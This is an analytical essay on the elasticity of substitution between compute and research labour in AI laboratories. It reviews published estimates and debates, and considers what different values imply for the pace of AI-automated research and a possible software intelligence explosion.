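| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Only wage differences that follow local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

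The estimate of 1.49, from data since 2020, has a standard error of more than 0.6, so it is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Researchers may have become better at using compute, which could have raised both their wages and their use of compute. To account for this, the estimate in the fifth row uses only the part of laboratories' wages that follows the general level of pay for skilled workers nearby.

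The data are rough because the headcounts include sales and support staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that a laboratory can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. A fast-growing company may be limited by how many newcomers it can train and manage. It would then buy more compute per worker for a reason unrelated to wages, and the estimate of σ would be too high.

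### Allowing for better algorithms

The adjustment in the last row of the table changes the first estimate the most. Readers of an earlier version had objected that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental prices did. Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and adjusted the price of compute accordingly. This lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it. The difference from 1 is not statistically significant.

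The adjustment appears to be incomplete, however. If better algorithms make compute effectively cheaper, they also give each worker more effective compute. With A for algorithmic efficiency, the equation should be

ln(AK/L) = constant + σ ln(Aw/r),

but the re-estimate includes A only on the right. Including it on both sides would almost certainly bring σ back above 1, and we can roughly estimate how far. If everything grew at a steady rate, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that compute per worker grew about 4.1-fold a year and relative wages about 1.7-fold. Efficiency that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute per worker then grew about 11.7-fold a year and its relative price changed 4.9-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.5.

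None of these figures separates the effect of prices from other trends. Suppose the true σ is 1, but laboratories wanted 2.4 times as much compute per worker each year for reasons unrelated to prices, such as the discovery that larger models reliably perform better. Compute per worker would then have grown about 4.1-fold a year, and the regression would have estimated σ at about 2.6. Economists who study manufacturing can avoid this problem by comparing thousands of plants that face different local wages, but Whitfill and Wu have only four laboratories, whose relative prices all moved in the same direction.

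### Near-frontier experiments by assumption

The second estimate has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute to one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K/T, the same in 2014 as in 2024. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

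Because K is always T/3, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from both sides leaves an equation that relates headcount to relative wages and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was almost unrelated to relative wages. The estimate contains no information about how many near-frontier experiments the laboratories ran.

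An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that over several years chips become 5 times cheaper, training runs grow 1,000-fold, a laboratory's staff grows fourfold and wages stay the same. A near-frontier experiment then costs 200 times as much as before. The σ we would calculate depends on how research compute changed relative to training compute.

| Research compute relative to training compute | Near-frontier experiments per worker | Implied σ |
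|---|---|---|
| Rises ninefold | Rise 2.25-fold | −0.15 |
| Stays constant | Fall fourfold | 0.26 |
| Falls ninefold | Fall 36-fold | 0.68 |
| Falls 50-fold | Fall 200-fold | 1 |

The assumption also affects the first estimate, because that estimate actually measures training compute per worker. If research compute grew more slowly than training compute, 2.58 is too high and −0.10 is too low, so correcting the error would bring the two estimates closer together.

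Later spending data do not support a constant third. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would mean that everything else took about nine times as much. OpenAI's accounts probably count many experiments as training. An error of the same factor every year would not bias σ, but the ratio of other compute to final training compute also seems to have changed. It probably rose in 2025, when OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute grew but its new flagship model took less compute to train than the previous one, according to Epoch AI. The ratio had probably fallen over the preceding decade. In the discussion of Forethought's research note, Davidson guesses that the largest training runs of 2015 would have taken far less than a tenth of a laboratory's compute.

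Nobody has published the yearly split for 2014 to 2023, which a proper estimate would need. More recent figures often cover only the total. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the first version. Adding training compute to the equation changes the coefficient on relative wages, which should not happen if compute is the right input. But this check is unreliable when research compute is calculated as a third of training compute. Any error in the figure for training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so training compute would look important even if the first version were correct.

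The second version also leaves out one of the main ways labour might replace compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for laboratories that learn about large models from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu hold constant how much smaller the experiments can be. In Jones's terms, a better way of extrapolating from small models is a new technique that saves compute, and a laboratory with more researchers might find one sooner. So σ could be 0 between labour and near-frontier experiments but higher between labour and compute.

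### Evidence from published vision models

An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), estimates σ from individual research papers instead of company totals. It covers 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, each scored on one of two standard tests, recognising what a picture shows or locating objects in it. The paper measures progress as a model's improvement over the models that researchers treated as the baseline at the time, and relates it to the compute used for the model and the ability of the research team.

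A neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers provided the measure of ability. It reduced information about the track records of each paper's authors to a single number, which it used to predict the paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. That number served as the measure of labour. Across both tests, 1 percent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more ability went with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress.

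These figures come from a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is always 1. To test whether σ is really 1, Besiroglu and colleagues added the squared difference between the logarithms of ability and compute to the equation. If σ is 1, this term should have no effect, because only the separate amounts of the two inputs matter. If σ is below 1, a team with a lot of one input and little of the other should do worse than the Cobb-Douglas function predicts. They re-estimated the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and the estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, with slightly higher values for the tasks with the most data.

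This is some evidence against rigid research, but the compute measured is what was used to train the published model, not what the team used for the experiments behind it. A σ of 1 therefore suggests that a better team can get the same improvement from a smaller model. We can't infer from it what would happen if a laboratory hired a thousand more researchers but got no more chips for experiments. The sample also includes only published models, so it leaves out ideas that failed because a team had too little compute.

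### Eight orders of magnitude

The history of the whole field covers a much wider range of inputs than either dataset. In a comment on Forethought's research note, Ryan Greenblatt argued that this history is evidence against a low σ, because compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and parallel labour by only three or four.

The CES function with equal weights illustrates the argument. If labour grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, compute per researcher rose about 30,000-fold. Suppose the two inputs were balanced in 2012, so that a 10 percent increase in either would have raised the pace of progress by about 5 percent. With a σ of 0.71, close to the estimate for manufacturing, a 10 percent increase in compute would now raise the pace by only about 0.15 percent, and laboratories would have little reason to spend billions on more chips. If the inputs are balanced today instead,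 extra researchers would have added almost nothing in 2012, which Greenblatt also finds hard to believe. With a σ of 0.83 and inputs balanced in 2012, 10 percent more compute would now raise the pace by about 1 percent, which is less implausible. Davidson concluded that anyone who applies this simple function to AI research should use a σ above 0.83.

Whitfill replied that the ratio of compute to researchers is hard to interpret without their relative price. Compute has become far cheaper relative to labour, so laboratories should use more of it per researcher unless the two are perfect complements. A 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.3 if compute became 1,000 times cheaper relative to labour, and about 0.7 if it became a million times cheaper.

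The correction is fair, but Greenblatt had also made an argument that accounts for prices. If σ were well below 1, laboratories should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, and he thinks they obviously have not. This argument leads to the same conclusion as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate and has the same weakness, which is that compute's share could also have grown because useful experiments became larger.

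Davidson replies that the argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments. He guesses that the number of these a laboratory can run has fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour has grown perhaps 100-fold, or only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If labour grew tenfold from a balanced start while the number of experiments stayed the same, a σ of 0.71 implies that doubling labour again would still raise the pace of progress by about 20 percent. Experiments would be scarcer relative to labour but not a hard limit, which Davidson finds roughly realistic.

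Another of Greenblatt's arguments also applies to near-frontier experiments. He imagined a company with OpenAI's chips and budget, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI, researchers much faster and better than OpenAI's should also bring a large gain, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit of better researchers ended at exactly today's level.

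Davidson answered that the slow company would have more compute than it could use and would not ask for more. Real researchers do ask for more, so experiments must already be a constraint. But he considers this thought experiment the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, because even the slow company could use extra compute, for instance to search automatically through many model designs. Greenblatt suggested that sceptics could defend their position by arguing that more compute might always help, while the benefit of extra labour is limited to some fixed multiple, whatever the amount of compute. An ordinary CES function cannot represent this, because it treats the two inputs symmetrically.

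### Tests that would settle more

Better records would improve these estimates, but the estimates would still depend on what laboratories chose to do. An experiment could vary the inputs directly. In 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough compute for that. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign both labour and compute to teams, but acknowledge that this would be expensive.

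The table shows the results such a trial would give at different values of σ, assuming the two inputs start out balanced and doubling both doubles output. Each figure is output relative to that of a team whose inputs did not change.

| σ | Labour doubled | Compute doubled | Both doubled | Labour increased tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2 | 2.8 |
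| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2 | 4.3 |

Doubling labour would be enough to tell whether research is perfectly rigid. Telling a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1 would take a much larger increase, because the results expected from a doubling, 1.40 and 1.41, are too close for any realistic trial to distinguish.

A laboratory is unlikely to give a team ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could give the team ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in such a trial. If the agents added little, σ might be low, or the agents might be poor researchers. To tell which, the laboratory would have to vary compute as well. If σ is low, the same agents should help much more in teams that also received extra compute, whereas poor researchers should help little in any team.

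If only near-frontier experiments count, a team given more labour but the same compute should gain little, however long the trial lasts. Davidson expects a small gain at first and a larger one once the team has reorganised its work, so a two-week trial could make research look more rigid than it is. If labour helps mainly through screening, the team should run experiments of the same size as before, but more of them should succeed.

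The cheapest proposal by Cunningham and colleagues is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The third question is needed to separate rigidity from ordinary diminishing returns. Suppose a manager expects 1.2 times as much progress with twice the researchers and 1.3 times as much with twice the compute. If σ is 1, doubling both should give 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times as much progress. A higher answer, such as 1.9, implies that σ is below 1, and a lower one implies that it is above 1. Managers have experienced changes of about this size, but their answers would be weak evidence about a hundredfold increase in labour.

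No laboratory appears to have published the results of such a trial or survey by early December 2026. Whitfill and Wu said in their 2025 paper that they planned to run randomised trials. A year later, in a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they still listed surveys and field experiments inside laboratories as future work. In October 2026, Tadepalli again cited the 2025 paper for the possibility that compute is a strong complement to research labour. The closest thing to the proposed survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers. The researchers estimated how much faster several years of progress would happen in a scenario with advanced AI, and discussed how greater efficiency might get around a shortage of compute. We cannot calculate σ from an overall speed-up without also knowing what extra compute would add.

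Changing prices may provide a natural test. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute became cheaper relative to labour, but now AI labour is becoming cheaper relative to experiments. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agents are also improving. If AI labour becomes ten times cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory with a σ of 2 should spend ten times as much on AI labour per dollar of experiments. With a σ of 1, spending per dollar of experiments should stay the same, and with a σ of 0.5 it should fall by about two thirds.

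In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share must have started at 1 percent or less. Much of the increase probably reflects AI taking over work that people used to do. That would be substitution of AI labour for human labour, which is compatible with any σ between labour and experiments. The share will become more informative once AI does most of the cognitive work, because further changes will then mainly reflect the choice between more thinking and more experiments.

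## How much does the answer change the expected pace of AI progress?

If AI systems take over a laboratory's research, its cognitive labour multiplies while its stock of chips stays the same. When σ is low, AI still cannot improve much faster than it does now. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this argument against a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. It uses the σ of 0.7 estimated for American manufacturing and concludes that the process would stall before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

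Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and that the true value could be 1 or more. Its other evidence is that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. Epoch AI made that observation in early 2025, before coding agents were widely used.

### A speed limit

Davidson wrote Forethought's research note partly as a reply. He uses the CES function, with the pace of AI software progress as its output, to calculate how much a given σ limits that pace. He sets today's pace, labour and compute to 1 and gives the two inputs equal weights. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits progress to about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. The limit is 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, and there is no limit if ρ is 0.

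| Cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, all four values of ρ give a pace between 2.4 and 3.2. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value makes little difference within this range until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This understates the difference, since the paces at the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three after three orders of magnitude, and by a factor of 16 after five.

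His range reflects which ceilings he finds believable. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He also distrusts estimates from other industries because they typically come from data in which labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, and because they measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In 2025 he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. By this he meant that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

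The ceilings also depend on the weights, so σ alone isn't enough to calculate them. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 for a ρ of −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for a ρ of −0.2.

### Three conditions for runaway growth

A faster pace may not last, because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu include this in an equation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A:

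dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ.

F is research effort, a CES function of research compute and cognitive labour. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. Constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year if φ is 1, but by a shrinking percentage as algorithms improve if φ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Whether growth accelerates without limit depends on σ. In the table, κ is the exponent on compute in the Cobb-Douglas function.

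| σ | Growth runs away if |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | φ + (1 − κ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, so additional AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Growth can then keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier to find. In that case, a fixed human staff would also produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

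If σ is 1, effort has no ceiling, but doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^(1−κ). This increase has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is above 1, compute hardly matters once labour is abundant, so effort grows as fast as labour and can more easily outweigh that difficulty.

The last two conditions are simpler in terms of the return to research, λ/(1 − φ). A return of 1 means research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the percentage growth rate constant. Growth runs away if the return exceeds 1 when σ is above 1, or if the return multiplied by 1 − κ exceeds 1 when σ is 1.

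Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI concluded that progress would fizzle out within an order of magnitude, but the equation provides one way to reach that conclusion. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so the return is 1. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to effort divided by efficiency. If effort can rise at most 5.7-fold, growth is back at today's rate by the time algorithms are 5.7 times as efficient. If the ceiling is 32-fold, this happens by the time they are 32 times as efficient.

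### Cheaper experiments

The condition for runaway growth when σ is below 1 assumes that better algorithms don't help with experiments. Davidson objects that they reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement doubles both labour and the number of experiments, research effort doubles at any σ. The condition is then φ + λ > 1 in all three cases.

In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill accepted the point and called it "an update for me". He added that if AI labour and experiments become more efficient at different rates and σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly becomes the bottleneck. He concluded that σ decides the outcome only if runaway growth is possible for one kind of efficiency but not the other. If the returns to research are high enough for both, growth runs away at any σ.

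Suppose better algorithms let the same chips run 1,000 times as many AI researchers but only ten times as many experiments. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, research effort rises 39-fold, compared with 4.9-fold if the number of experiments had stayed the same. The gains could well be this uneven, because experiments consist largely of training models, whereas using AI researchers only requires running models that are already trained.

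The objection is weaker if only near-frontier experiments matter. Better algorithms then also make the largest models more capable, so the laboratory cannot run more experiments of the required relative size than before. It could avoid this for a while by holding the capability of its largest models constant and training them with less and less compute.

### Slower growth without a ceiling

A σ of 1 removes the ceiling on research effort, but fixed compute still limits the gains from adding labour. If the exponent on compute is two thirds, the exponent on labour is one third, so a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold. Raising effort a thousandfold would take a billion times the labour.

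Early estimates of the return to research left out compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, treating labour as the only input. Its best data, for the chess program Stockfish, gave a return of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for four other fields, including computer vision, were above the threshold of 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from it, and each used only a single average growth rate for efficiency.

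In 2025, Anson Ho and Whitfill adjusted such estimates for compute. They guessed that compute made up between 59 and 75 percent of AI laboratories' research spending. They set the exponent on compute at two thirds, because compute's share of spending equals its exponent in a laboratory that minimises its costs. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms in the field became about three times as efficient each year. From these figures, they estimated a return of about 0.96.

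If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour grows, so Ho and Whitfill multiplied the return by one third, which leaves about 0.32. Their central estimates of the return based on counts of published papers were above 1, but the same adjustment brings them all below 1.

Agreeing that σ is 1 would not settle the dispute, because Davidson reaches a different conclusion at that value. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, his earlier report with Daniel Eth, weighs the feedback from AI researchers against diminishing returns. It assumed a ρ of 0, equivalent to a σ of 1. Davidson later called that probably a bit too high, but he still thinks returns would be comfortably high enough for runaway growth if ρ were 0. Runaway growth would then require an unadjusted return above 2 with an exponent of one half on compute, or above 3 with Ho and Whitfill's exponent.

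In Jones's model, the exponent on compute is β/(α+β), so an exponent of two thirds means that β is twice α, and that techniques with outstanding compute efficiency are much rarer than those with outstanding labour efficiency. Growth runs away only if α/(α+β) multiplied by the return exceeds 1. If the return is 2, α must be larger than β, and if the return is 1.5, α must be more than twice β. If the return is 1 or less, growth cannot run away, whatever the tail exponents are.

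The stock of techniques also has to be large enough for the Cobb-Douglas formula to hold. With a β of 2, smooth substitution over a thousandfold range requires about a million techniques.

Ho and Whitfill's figure of two thirds is uncertain because spending shares can be far from their long-run values, as they were in Jones's simulated economy.

### A large gain in the first year

Progress could still be very fast for a while without accelerating indefinitely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. Suppose a laboratory's labour suddenly rises a thousandfold and then keeps growing in proportion to efficiency, while its chips stay fixed and each experiment needs as much compute as before. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, we can calculate how much its algorithmic efficiency grows in the first year. At today's pace,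 it would triple.

| σ | Compute has a weight of one half | Compute has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | 17 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 337 | 24 |

None of these cases meets the condition for runaway growth. But with a σ of 1 and equal weights, the laboratory makes more than five years of progress, at today's pace, in a single year. Raising the weight on compute to two thirds reduces this to just under three years, and lowering σ to 0.83 instead would reduce it by about as much. With the lowest σ and the higher weight, a thousandfold increase in labour hardly changes progress in the first year.

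These figures probably overstate the gains for a given σ, because they leave out duplicated work and experiments that have to run one after another. Experiments that needed less compute would raise the figures.

### How close is AI research to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback without choosing a value for σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

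On past trends, algorithmic efficiency has to rise by about 15 percent to add one point to the index, assuming that better algorithms raise capabilities as much as an equal increase in training compute does. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. A 15 percent gain in efficiency therefore requires 15 percent more research effort, so a one-point gain in capability leads to another only if it raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate even if human labour and compute stopped growing.

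The measured productivity gain is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points gives the 9 percent figure. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain.

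Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only engineers' own work, which is one part of research effort. If labour has an exponent of one third, making it four times as productive raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. If engineers had become 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and reached four times their original productivity over the last eight, the recent return would be about 12 percent.

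The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. If tenfold were right and effort had still grown threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the measured 9 percent. Effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since laboratories now use far more AI labour, which would raise the threshold again. A note by two of the same researchers for the research organisation METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

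The calibration describes the feedback at one moment, and σ affects how long it can stay strong. With balanced inputs and equal weights, 10 percent more labour raises research effort by about 5 percent at any σ. If labour then grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, another 10 percent adds about 5 percent if σ is 1, but only about 2 percent if σ is 0.83 and 0.6 percent if σ is 0.71. AI research could therefore cross the threshold for acceleration and later fall back below it, unless experiments also came to need less compute.
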